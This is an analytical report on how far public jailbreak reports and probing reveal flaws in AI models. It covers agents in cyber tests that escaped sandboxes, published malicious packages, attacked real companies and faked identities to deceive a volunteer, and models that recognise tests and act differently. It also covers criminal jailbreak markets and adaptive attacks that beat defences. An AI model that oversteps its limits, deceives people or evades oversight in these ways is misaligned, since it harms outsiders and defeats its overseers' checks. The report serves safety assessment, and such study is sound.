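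Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) followed a review of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. In each incident, a single copy of Claude was trying to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic had told Claude it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in the exercises, which the security company Irregular had built, left the connection open. OpenAI has disclosed that a misconfiguration at Irregular also let OpenAI's models reach the internet during tests.

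In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 published malicious software on PyPI, the main public source of Python packages. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and Mythos 5 used credentials from one of them to enter a real company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. An unreleased research model broke into an unrelated company's system but stopped when it identified the system as real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried eight times to give up on a task that had become impossible, but the command for giving up didn't work. The model broke into an outside system while looking for another solution.

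Anthropic first called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment. By September, it had decided that the models were also at fault. It said they had shown biased reasoning, by interpreting evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had recklessly pursued the task despite possible harm. The later view is better supported because the earlier one relied heavily on the models' stated beliefs.

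AISI's *Incident Report* describes tests in which the testers deliberately allowed internet access. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. This happened in 9 of the 43 runs that used Mythos 5 and 1 of the 35 that used GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent that nobody had told to deceive anyone created fake identities to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into an open-source project. The volunteer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

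AISI sees no clear sign of similar activity outside tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says cybersecurity tests are unusually likely to produce such behaviour because they reward persistence and creative ways around obstacles, and because testers run them thousands of times. The incidents therefore don't show how often these models would misbehave in other work. But there have been other failures of this general kind. METR has documented 44 cases in which major developers' agents acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

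### Why chat users could not have found these failures

A member of the public could not have completed the same exercises with Fable 5, because Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers would have ended the session. Anthropic ran these classifiers on the three incidents it had reported in July, and they triggered within the first 7,000 tokens because the instructions described an attack. When Anthropic gave them only the model's actions, they still flagged more than 40% of the steps in each run, and one flagged step is enough to end a session.

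ChatGPT customers also use a different setup from OpenAI's testers. In a test that OpenAI built after the incident, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. Suppose a failure occurs in one run in ten without them and one in 1,000 with them. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the customer version fails less than once in 1,000 runs would take about 3,000 runs without a failure, or 30,000 hours if each run lasts ten hours.

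The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours. Mythos 5 reached the real internet at its 30th action and had settled on its plan by about the 70th, but it did not publish the malicious package until after about 1,400 actions. Someone who watched only the first hour might have seen nothing worse than odd planning.

Short tests can also make a model look more obedient than it is. Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with an added reminder to stay within the limits of the task. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% when it came three turns earlier. A person who gives a chatbot an instruction and checks its next reply measures something close to the 90% figure.

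The public can still see some related behaviour. Many people give long tasks to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which has an automatic mode that checks each action for danger. Those checks would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. In simulated coding and data tasks that it couldn't finish within its sandbox, Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59% of runs. Fable 5 is the same model, so a customer who unknowingly gives it an impossible coding task could see something similar if they read the record of its actions.

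### Models that recognise a test

Access to a model is of limited use if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. It may behave better because it has learned what testers want, or worse because it concludes that nobody can get hurt.

Suppose searchers would find a flaw ten times on average if the model never detected their attempts, but it detects 90% of them and behaves well on those. The expected number of finds, λ, then falls from 10 to 1. If searchers could otherwise reach every flaw and every find is reported, an absence of reports lowers a 50% probability of a flaw to 27%, rather than to 0.005%. If the model detects every attempt, the absence of reports provides no evidence about whether a flaw exists.

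Anthropic's investigation measured how well Mythos 5 could tell a real system from a simulated one. The researchers took the outputs the model had received during its run and showed them one at a time to fresh copies of it. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be from real systems. During the run, Mythos 5 clearly described the evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. It treated the outputs as part of a simulation in 72% and didn't address the question in the other 27%. A model can therefore be much better at recognising a real system than its writing during a task suggests.

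Mythos 5's stated belief was also a poor predictor of its behaviour. Just before it committed to publishing the package, the researchers added signs that the internet was real. It then mentioned this possibility in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but still acted outside its sandbox in about 45%, much as before. Only an explicit statement that the target was on the public internet stopped it from publishing by the route it had planned. Mythos 5 also admitted possible harm more often when told that the operators would not read its answer (27% of the time, compared with 13%), although Anthropic does not consider this a large effect.

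The researchers then built a simulated exercise that had no solution within the rules. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had correctly concluded that at least part of its surroundings was fake. The percentages therefore don't show how often these models would do the same if convinced that everything was real. Anthropic suspects that its models tend to assume they are in a simulation because so much of their training takes place in one.

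If models behave worse when they think they are being tested, public probing should expose more failures than ordinary use, and a lack of reported failures should be stronger evidence of safety. But a model concealing bad behaviour would have a reason to behave better under testing, and these experiments don't measure how often that happens. Anthropic warns that auditing will probably become harder as models grow more capable, partly because they may recognise evaluations and behave well only during them.

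### How much public evidence still transfers

Developers can reply that their public and private versions share most of their training and therefore many of their failures. Some evidence supports this. Before Anthropic discovered the incidents, it had reported that Fable 5 took part in price-fixing during a business test and justified it, although the model had earlier called the practice unethical. This was a milder case of the biased reasoning that Mythos 5 showed on the real internet.

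Finding harmful behavior in Fable 5 is stronger evidence about Mythos 5 than finding none. If Fable 5 does something harmful despite its safeguards, Mythos 5 probably would too, since removing a filter rarely makes a model safer. But when Fable 5 does nothing harmful, the filter may be the only reason, and Mythos 5 could still cause harm without it.

The probability model can include this. Let t be the probability that a flaw in the restricted version also appears in the public one, and let u be the unreached share for flaws in the public version. For someone who relies on public probing to judge the restricted version, the unreached share is

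1 − t(1 − u)

With u = 0.3 and an initial probability of 50%, silence can lower the probability of a flaw in the public version to 23%. For flattery, t might be 0.9, and silence could then lower the probability for the restricted version to no less than 27%. For recklessness during a long cyberattack, t might be only 0.05. Silence could then lower the probability only to 49%, so public testing would provide almost no evidence about the restricted version.

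The value of t also depends on how much training the versions share. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share all of it, but a public model and an unreleased research model may not. Anthropic trained another version of Mythos 5 from a point midway through one stage of its training, adding more exercises that teach a model to accept limits. That version averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 (best) to 10, compared with about 4.1 for Mythos 5. Anthropic had left early versions of such exercises out of Mythos 5's training, partly because its staff found the model more usable without them, and now considers that a mistake.

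## How many successful attacks stay secret?

Someone may find a flaw that the public never hears about. How often this happens depends on the reporting share, s. Nobody has measured s for AI models, because any count of discovered flaws leaves out the ones kept secret.

When few finders report a flaw, the absence of reports is much weaker evidence that the flaw doesn't exist. Suppose a flaw is within everyone's reach, and searchers would find it ten times on average. If every finder reports it, the chance of no report is e^(−10), or about 0.005%. If only one finder in ten reports it, the average number of reports is one, and the chance of no report is e^(−1), or 37%. In that case, an assessor who began with a 50% probability that the flaw exists would still put it at 27% after seeing no reports.

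If finders decide independently whether to report the flaw, the number who stay silent doesn't depend on the number who report it. So if the flaw exists, an average of nine people have found it and said nothing, even when no report has appeared. The chance that somebody has a working attack is therefore also almost exactly 27%.

### Reasons to keep quiet

A criminal who reports a jailbreak will probably lose the use of it, because the developer will try to block it. Selling it privately may also pay more than a bounty. In *Taking Stock*, a study of software flaws, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) write that malicious buyers will almost always pay more for a flaw than the software's maker will, and sometimes far more.

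People with no criminal plans may fear for their accounts. Grok's acceptable use policy, according to SiliconANGLE, bans jailbreaking outright, so a customer who reports a jailbreak of Grok may be admitting to a breach of the rules. Others may fear the courts. Chawake (2026), in *usbliter8 lawsuit forces ‘unpatchable’ iPhone hack offline*, describes a lawsuit that accuses a researcher of stealing trade secrets, in which a judge ordered an iPhone exploit offline. The case has nothing to do with language models, but anyone thinking of publishing an attack on a large company's product could draw a lesson from it. (Legal protection for researchers comes up again later.)

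Some finders have signed a confidentiality agreement, as participants in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty had to. They still tell the developer, so s may be close to 1 for OpenAI and close to 0 for everyone else. Others keep quiet because they think publication would do harm, which is the kind of reason Anthropic and OpenAI gave for withholding their cryptographic findings.

Someone who finds a flaw may also report it without getting it fixed. According to iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a security researcher and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University found seven ways to jailbreak language models, two of which worked on Claude. The researcher says that Anthropic marked both as "resolved", that one still worked months later with the same prompts, and that the company didn't answer further reports. This is one person's account, but people who have had such an experience may not report the next flaw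 they find.

These motives affect some groups much more than others. Suppose that, of the ten expected finds, hobbyists make two and report half of them, while criminals make eight and report none. The expected number of reports is again one, and the chance of no reports is 37%. If the criminals search four times as hard, they make 32 finds on average, but the chance of no reports stays at 37%. If the hobbyists search twice as hard, it falls to 14%. An assessor who draws conclusions from a lack of reports should therefore count only the effort of people who would report what they find.

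The absence of public reports is even weaker evidence of safety when the people who find attacks share the same reasons to publish or stay silent. Suppose the number of finders follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of ten. If each finder independently has a 50% chance of reporting, the chance of no report is e^(−5), or 0.7%. But if they all work under the same terms, and an outsider thinks those terms are equally likely to let everyone publish or nobody, the chance of no report is about 50% from the outsider's perspective.

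### What criminal markets sell

Criminal markets are one of the few places where outsiders can look for unreported attacks. The most systematic study, *Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024), is now old. It searched nine underground markets and forums for 145 keywords related to language models and collected 13,353 listings from November 2022 to October 2023. Only 25 of these advertised a malicious language-model service, covering 14 different services in total.

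The researchers tried to get a copy of each service to see how it worked. They obtained nine, two of them free. Three relied on jailbreak prompts, five ran on models that the researchers class as "uncensored", meaning that they produce harmful content without any deliberate filtering, and one ran on an ordinary commercial model. The researchers did not learn how the other five services worked. They paid for three of these, including the well-known WormGPT, but never received access. WormGPT nevertheless received $28,325 in cryptocurrency in less than two months.

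Lin and colleagues also found 198 free tools of the same kind on Poe and FlowGPT, two sites where anyone can publish a customised chatbot. Of the 182 jailbreak prompts they collected from these tools and the paid services, 127 were not secret. They were displayed on the tools' own pages, where anyone at OpenAI or Anthropic could have read them. The researchers alerted both sites in autumn 2023, but 150 of the 198 tools were still available the following March.

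None of this gives an estimate of s. The researchers could find only advertised or published tools that matched their keywords, and they warn that relying on available data may have biased the study. Some sellers also suspected them of being investigators. Someone who used a jailbreak alone, or sold it to a few trusted buyers, would not appear in the data.

*Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) reports research by the security company Cato Networks on a Russian-speaking criminal who uses the name Trim. On 31 March 2026, Trim posted a tutorial on a Russian-language forum with six ways to get round Claude Opus's safeguards. By 21 June, Trim was advertising a commercial tool for finding weaknesses in websites, built on jailbroken Claude models. Trim had paid an unofficial reseller $4 for access to Claude.

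Trim claimed that one method worked in 90% of attempts, but Trim had a product to sell. Another forum member did confirm the methods in a detailed reply. Trim also recommended other companies' models for when Claude refused, so the jailbreaks evidently did not always work. Members of the criminal forum knew the techniques for almost four months before Mascellino's article appeared in July. The techniques count as secret during that time only if Anthropic was not reading the forum.

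The second case is Kriminal.ai, a website that sells an "AI that answers everything" from $12.99 a month. It adds a jailbreak prompt to each request and sells the answers from other companies' models under its own name. Its operators deny that it is a jailbreak of somebody else's model, but ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* shows that the website's own code lists Grok as the main model and Mistral and Llama models for special tasks. The service also offers Claude, though the code doesn't reveal how the operators get access to it.

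Kriminal claims on its home page to have more than 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages, which would be only about eight messages per user. ThreatDown points out that none of Kriminal's suppliers can see the whole business. The payment company sees a payment but not its purpose, and the model supplier sees requests but not who typed them. As of August, the companies involved had not said publicly whether they had acted against the accounts.

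### Jailbreaks, stolen accounts and fraud

Much of what these markets sell provides no evidence about a model's safeguards. Sophos researchers have seen forum members offer access to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok through shared accounts and other people's API keys, the codes that let software use a paid model. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* describes a single collection of stolen data that contained thousands of valid login tokens for technology and AI companies and dozens of API keys. Someone who buys a stolen account can avoid paying the AI company and act under the owner's name, but the model still refuses the same requests it would refuse from the owner.

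Attackers don't need a secret jailbreak for an open-weight model, because anyone who has a copy can retrain it to stop refusing. Criminal use of such a model is therefore weak evidence of how well a commercial model would resist the same person. Some products are also fraudulent. Okta warns that resellers may advertise a leading model and supply a cheaper one, which the buyer may not notice. Rapid7 describes the criminal AI market of 2026 as volatile and prone to hype, with some useful services and others that are little more than public models at inflated prices.

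The remaining services use real jailbreaks, but often of models that are easy to jailbreak. Cato Networks found that several tools sold as WormGPT probably ran on Mistral's models and Grok, CyberScoop reported in 2025. Kriminal relies mainly on Grok. In FAR.AI's comparison, Grok 4.5 was far cheaper to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5. A criminal who only wants malicious code or a convincing email has little reason to attack the harder models.

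Few criminals may be searching for flaws in the models that are harder to break, which would mean fewer flaws are found and kept secret. But the criminals who do search probably want something the easier models can't provide, and they have the most to lose by revealing what they find.

### The jailbreak that its finder withheld

In July 2026, Pliny the Liberator, a well-known jailbreaker, said he had found a universal technique but was withholding it. It is unusual for the public to know even that someone claims to have found a secret technique.

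Outsiders cannot test a technique they haven't seen, so they must judge the claim by other evidence. Pliny has published many working jailbreaks, which gives the claim some support. But a month earlier he had claimed to have "liberated" Claude Fable 5 shortly after its release, as SecurityWeek reported, and Anthropic disputed how much he had achieved. Someone who sincerely reports a technique can easily overestimate it after trying it on a few subjects.

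That same month, *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter about security research, reported that the UK institute had found universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol. These make a claim like Pliny's more plausible, but they don't confirm his technique, because the institute found them itself.

Tests by 0DIN, which keeps a catalogue of jailbreaks, also suggest that the jailbreaks people talk about are a small part of those that exist. In June 2026, when the news was about one jailbreak of Fable 5, 0DIN tested its catalogue on the model and found that 11 worked. The government suspended the model before the test was finished, so the full number may be higher. The same catalogue contained 130 jailbreaks that worked on Claude Opus 4.7 and 91 that worked on Opus 4.8. However, 0DIN promotes a scanner for such tests, and some of the 11 may already have been public.

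### How long software flaws stay secret

Researchers know more about secret flaws in ordinary software, largely because of one unusual dataset. The RAND Corporation study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) examined 207 zero-days, flaws that attackers know about before the software's maker does. The zero-days came from a private group that RAND calls BUSBY. The group has supplied attack tools to governments, according to Dark Reading's *Stockpiling 0-Day Bugs Not So Dangerous After All, RAND Study Shows*.

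In data from 2002 to 2016, a flaw stayed out of public view for an average of 6.9 years after its private discovery. About 5.8% of the flaws became public in a given year because somebody else had found them, and less than 1% did over 90 days. Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* reports that more than half of the flaws were still unknown to the public when the study came out.

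Herr, Schneier and Morris found much more overlap. They studied 2,679 reported flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Android and the encryption library OpenSSL, nearly all of high or critical severity, and counted how many had a second, independent report. The share was 12.7% overall, 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. For OpenSSL it was 3.5%, or two flaws out of 57, and OpenSSL's records don't even show that two groups found Heartbleed.

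The two studies' results differ mainly because they counted different things. Ablon and Bogart started with flaws that skilled people had chosen for use in attacks and asked how often the public discovered them. Herr and colleagues started with flaws that had already been reported and asked how often someone else reported them too. A flaw that one volunteer has found is probably easier to find than one a government would pay for, so we would expect reported flaws to be rediscovered more often. Figures from the bounty company Bugcrowd fit this explanation. People rediscovered 16.9% of the most severe flaws in its data, compared with 28.1% of those one level below.

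Other differences push the estimates in both directions. Herr and colleagues' rates are too low because they could count a second report only if it arrived before the maker published a fix, since few people report a flaw that everyone knows about. But many of their finders read the same news and used similar tools, so some rediscoveries may not have been independent. RAND had reliable dates for only about 61% of its flaws, and its source may not be typical of secret holders.

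Neither study can show how often two parties secretly hold the same flaw. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* notes that critics of government stockpiles worry most about this overlap, whereas RAND measured how often flaws became public. A leak of the NSA's attack tools provides limited evidence. Herr and colleagues note that someone else had already found one of five serious flaws in the leak, and the software's maker had fixed it. That is 20%, but a sample of five is too small for a reliable estimate.

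The software figures suggest that a skilled attacker who finds a flaw in an AI model has a good chance of keeping it secret. A leading model may be on sale for only a few months before a newer one replaces it. If its hardest jailbreaks were like RAND's zero-days, someone else would find and disclose fewer than one in a hundred within 90 days. Easy jailbreaks are probably rediscovered more often, as flaws in Android are, because thousands of people are trying similar things. A lack of public reports is therefore least informative about the attacks that take the most skill to find.

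### What developers can see in their logs

Companies that run their own models can discover some unreported attacks by searching conversation records for signs of misuse, which makers of ordinary software usually can't do. In September 2025, for example, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity by a group it later linked to the Chinese state. The group had bypassed Claude's safeguards and was using the model to attack about 30 organisations, succeeding in a few cases. It had no reason to report the jailbreak. Anthropic closed the group's accounts and published a description of the attack in November.

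A developer that detects successful attacks can learn of many more of them than the public does. Suppose again that searchers would find a flaw ten times on average and that one finder in ten reports it. If the developer also notices half of the other finds in its logs, it learns of 55% of all finds. The chance that it learns of none is e^(−5.5), or about 0.4%, compared with 37% for the public. The developer's silence is then evidence that no such flaw exists, but only if the public can trust the developer to announce what it finds.

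The 50% figure is invented, and the true figure is probably lower for the best attacks. An attack that fools a model's filter may also fool the software that searches the logs. A reseller like Kriminal mixes many customers' requests in one account, and requests from a stolen account appear under the owner's name. Developers see nothing when someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer.

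Anthropic and OpenAI both publish threat reports about accounts they have closed. These reports describe real cases that no bounty or contest would have produced, including what the attackers wanted and whether the model helped. Many of the cases involve no jailbreak, because a criminal who asks for a translation or help with ordinary code may never be refused. The companies also choose which cases to publish, and they cannot include the ones they missed. A threat report can therefore prove that attackers did not report some of their successful attacks, but a short report may mean either that few attacks succeeded or that the company noticed few.

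## What does a fall in reported jailbreaks show after patching?

Developers usually try to block the jailbreaks they learn about. If reports then become rarer, the model may be safer, or people may have stopped finding or reporting the remaining flaws. A June 2026 jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 is unusually easy to trace from the first report to the fix.

### From report to fix

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. Within days, researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way round its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on 11 June, during a call about something else,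 and that they encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) adds that at least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening and the next morning.

On 12 June, the government demanded that Anthropic fix the jailbreak or withdraw its models. Officials say they spent hours trying to persuade the company, while a source at Anthropic says the company got 90 minutes' notice and no details of the threat. Soon after 5 p.m., the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get approval before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had withdrawn both models from everyone.

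The government was concerned that the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities. An official told Axios that other companies' models did not pose the same threat because none surpassed the bar Mythos set. Officials thought they had "proof" that Amazon's findings raised national security concerns, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, and one called the export controls a last resort. The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the controls. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports a separate worry that China had gained access to Mythos.

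Anthropic thought the jailbreak was minor. It found that less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. As a safety margin, Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless. It believed the technique got some of these requests through but did not unlock the abilities that make Mythos 5 dangerous. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any defender would ask.

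The comparison with weaker models is good evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report gave attackers little they didn't already have. It is weaker evidence about what else the technique might have produced, which is presumably what worried the officials.

Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says the answers that still get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that users had already complained that the first version was too restrictive. Government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned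 the next day.

The 99% figure applies only to the technique that Amazon reported. It doesn't show how well the classifier would block a different one.

### Grading a jailbreak

The two sides had no agreed way to describe a jailbreak's severity. After Fable 5's return, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

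The level depends on the sum of four scores. Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have, and breadth is how many different offensive tasks it works for. Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack. Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. Assessors can raise the final level, for instance if no quick fix exists, but can't lower it.

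A jailbreak with no capability gain is CJS-0, whatever its other scores. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software, which became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell just before then would have been serious, but today it would be CJS-0 because every scanner detects the flaw. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would also score at or near zero for capability gain.

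Discoverability is on the scale because a technique that attackers can't get poses little immediate danger. A public jailbreak gets the full score, while one that takes months of specialist work to find, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, gets zero. The score can therefore jump if someone posts the technique online, even though the model hasn't changed. Scoring this way is sensible for deciding what to fix first, but a low score is only limited reassurance, since a criminal may have found the same technique and kept it secret.

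In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a rating system for AI jailbreaks modelled on CVSS, the usual severity scale for software flaws. The proposed system covers capability gains, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*).

A simple count of reports ignores severity. If each CJS level were five times as serious as the one below, one critical jailbreak would be as serious as 125 low-level ones. The number of reports could then fall by three-quarters while most of the danger remained.

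### Why reports can fall

Nobody outside Anthropic could use Fable 5 between 12 June and 1 July, so the public could not look for new jailbreaks in it. A drop in reports during those weeks would not have been evidence that the model had improved. Less obvious changes in who is searching can also reduce reports without any improvement in the model. For example, jailbreakers may move on to a newer model, much as bug hunters move to newer bounty programmes.

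Public reports can also fall because people report jailbreaks privately instead. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne for reporting cyber jailbreaks, so some that people would once have posted on social media may now go only to the company. Anthropic also keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, partly to study and stop jailbreaks. If a developer closes a prober's account, that person will probably report less, whether or not the flaw remains.

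A fall can also reflect real progress. There may be fewer flaws, or each may take more skill and time to find, as in the UK institute's comparison of two systems released six months apart. But a patch may instead block only the wording of known attacks and leave the underlying weakness in place, which stops people who copy jailbreaks but not those who invent them.

The table compares these causes by what would happen if testers repeated a search for new attacks with the same effort.

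| Cause of the fall | Is the model harder to misuse? | Finds in the repeated search |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer flaws | Yes | Fall |
| Harder flaws | Yes, though less so for determined attackers | Fall |
| Fewer searchers | No | Stay the same |
| Private reporting | Only if the developer fixes what it learns | Stay the same until it does |
| Bans | Only for people who can't get another account | Stay the same, if the testers keep their access |
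| Patches for known wording | Only for people who copy attacks | Change little |

### Repeating a search with the same effort

Suppose a model has 400 flaws, and the public has a 10% chance of finding and reporting each one in a given month. The expected number of reports is 400 × 0.1 = 40 a month. A year later, that number has dropped to 10.

The developer may have removed 300 of the 400 flaws while the public searches as hard as before, which gives 100 × 0.1 = 10 reports a month. Alternatively, all 400 flaws may remain while effective effort (search effort multiplied by the share of finds that people report) has fallen from 0.1 to 0.025, which gives 400 × 0.025 = 10. The monthly count would be the same in both cases, even over many years.

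To tell whether the number of flaws has fallen, the developer could hire testers for a fixed number of hours at the start and again a year later, with the same skills, tools and access. Suppose the system starts with 400 flaws and the testers have a 5% chance of finding each one. They should find about 20 in the first test. In the second, they should find about five if 300 flaws have gone, and about 20 if none have. If the developer treats ten or fewer finds in the second test as a sign of improvement, it will be wrong only about 1% of the time in either case.

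This test can't show whether patching removed flaws or only made them harder to find. If all 400 flaws remain but each is four times as hard to find, the second test will also find about five. A much longer test would help distinguish the two cases. With 20 times the effort, testers would find about 63 of the 100 flaws in the first case and about 88 of the 400 in the second. If patching only made the flaws harder to find, the short test would overstate how much better protected the model is against an attacker with a lot of time.

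Keeping effort constant between tests is hard. The same testers will have learned from the first round, and new ones may be better or worse. Tools also improve, so a second test might find as many flaws as the first even if the developer has made real progress. The testers must also look for new attacks instead of replaying old ones.

### How well patches hold against new attacks

A good patch can block more than the reported prompt. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) gave several defences one successful example from each of six known kinds of jailbreak. They then had a language model write up to 1,000 similar attacks of each kind and used these to improve the defences. The best method retrained the filter that checks users' requests. Averaged over three models, it cut the success rate by a factor of more than 240 for further attacks of the same kinds, and by a factor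 of more than 15 for altered versions. It hardly increased refusals of harmless questions.

When the researchers retrained the filter on the original examples alone, attacks of both sorts still succeeded about 12% of the time, compared with 1.3% when they added the generated examples. A patch based on a single report may therefore block little beyond the reported attack unless the developer also looks for variations.

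Peng and colleagues chose their altered attacks in advance, and each belonged to a kind of jailbreak that the defence had already been exposed to. They note that attackers who know how the defence works might design new attacks around it. They also assume that the developer can identify successful jailbreaks afterwards, which it can't always do when the people who find them keep them secret. A quick patch comes too late if a single harmful answer can cause serious damage.

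Attackers succeed far more often when they adapt to a defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), written by a team that included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, re-tested 12 published defences with attacks tailored to each. The original papers had reported attack success rates close to zero for most of these defences, but the tailored attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

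Three of the 12 defences relied on training a model with known attacks. In a standard test, existing attacks had beaten one of these three only 2% of the time, but the tailored attacks beat it 96% of the time and beat another 100% of the time. The tailored attacks also beat three of the four filters in the study more than 90% of the time, and the fourth 71% of the time. In a separate contest, more than 500 participants together found a successful attack in every case the researchers set. Automated search succeeded 69% of the time on a selected subset of these cases.

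These figures don't show what resources such attacks would need against a commercial model. Nasr and colleagues assumed that attackers had plenty of computing power, and in the filter tests the automated attacks could use the filter's confidence score, which customers usually can't see. The researchers still consider filters useful for stopping unsophisticated attackers. But their results show that a near-zero success rate for old attacks is poor evidence of how well new ones will work.

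The two studies are compatible if patches mostly stop people who reuse or slightly alter known jailbreaks. Since many public attempts are copies, such patches could greatly reduce the number of reports. Suppose a month's 40 reports include 36 variations on known jailbreaks and four new kinds. A patch that stops 94% of the variations would reduce the total to about six, even if new kinds were as easy to find as before and still accounted for four reports. An assessor should therefore count new kinds separately.

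### Forecasting from a series of fixes

Engineers have long used reliability growth models to forecast how a system will improve as people find and fix its faults. In a simple version, a system has N faults, and each causes failures at a rate b. The average time to the next failure is then 1/(Nb). Each fix reduces N by one, so the gaps between failures grow. In the earlier example with constant effort, reducing the number of flaws from 400 to 100 would lengthen the average gap between reports from 18 hours to three days. To make a forecast, an engineer fits the model to past gaps and extends the trend.

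Models differ in their assumptions, for instance about whether some faults cause more failures than others. Zhao and colleagues applied eight models to 51 months of Waymo's self-driving road tests, in which human drivers had taken control 528 times. The models' forecasts disagreed, and most were consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic. After the researchers corrected the forecasts for each model's past errors, most of the models they compared gave a median distance to the next takeover of about 7,000 to 8,000 miles.

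Such forecasts can help a company plan its tests, but Zhao and colleagues warn against using them to decide whether a system is safe enough when serious failures must be very rare. The latest software change might have made failures much more common, and the forecast wouldn't reflect this until the next failure occurred. A long record of accurate forecasts doesn't remove the problem, because that record covers only earlier changes.

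The problem is worse for language models. Developers may replace the whole model after a few months, which can introduce many new flaws at once instead of removing one. Waymo also recorded the miles its cars drove. Without a similar count of jailbreak attempts, longer gaps between reports could mean only that fewer people are searching. Attackers also try new methods when a developer blocks the old ones, whereas roads don't change in response to a software update.

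### What an old version's record is worth

The safety standard IEC 61508 accepts past use as evidence only if neither the system nor its conditions of use have changed. In *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) consider this too strict, since a small change rarely makes a reliable system dangerous. They use conservative Bayesian inference to calculate how much of the old evidence an assessor can keep. The assessor states only the beliefs they can justify, and the method finds the lowest confidence in the new version that is consistent with those beliefs and the operating history.

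One of their examples compares self-driving cars with human drivers, who cause about one death per 100 million miles. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that each version of a car is at least a hundred times safer than human drivers, and 95% confident that the new version is no worse than the old one. The old version has driven 460 million miles without a fatality, and the new one has not driven at all.

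If the company had left the car unchanged, this record would justify 99.9% confidence that it was at least as safe as a human driver. For the new version, Salako and colleagues' formula gives only about 94%. Almost all the doubt comes from the 5% chance that the update made the car worse, and miles driven by the old version can't reduce that chance.

The old record still reduces the testing needed for 95% confidence in the new version, from 75.5 million miles without a fatality to about 17 million. But driving the old version further would not help, because beyond about 460 million miles the guaranteed confidence in the new version starts to fall. This happens because the assessor's stated beliefs allow for the possibility that an excellent old version was replaced by one just bad enough to miss the target. Salako and colleagues think readers will rightly find such a belief unreasonable.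 They suggest that an assessor who gets this result should check whether their stated beliefs leave out something they know about the update.

The 95% therefore needs its own justification, such as how often similar updates have made a system worse. An independent safety monitor added to an unchanged system can justify a high figure, because it should stop some failures without causing new ones. An extra filter on an unchanged language model is similar, if the old filters stay in place. If the developer retrains an existing filter instead, the new version might miss attacks that the old one caught.

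There is much less reason for confidence when the whole model is replaced. An update can improve one kind of behaviour and worsen another, as happened with GPT-5.6. Salako and colleagues' calculations also assume that the old version never failed. Most AI models have a long list of known jailbreaks, so the calculations don't directly apply to their resistance to misuse.

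## How could the failures that public probing misses be estimated?

A developer can estimate how many flaws searchers miss by planting flaws in a model, asking people who don't know what they are to look for them, and counting the misses. Suppose a developer plants 20 flaws and the searchers find eight, a detection rate of 40%. If the same people also find 30 flaws that nobody planted, those 30 are probably about 40% of the unplanted flaws. The model would have about 75 unplanted flaws in total, with 45 still to find.

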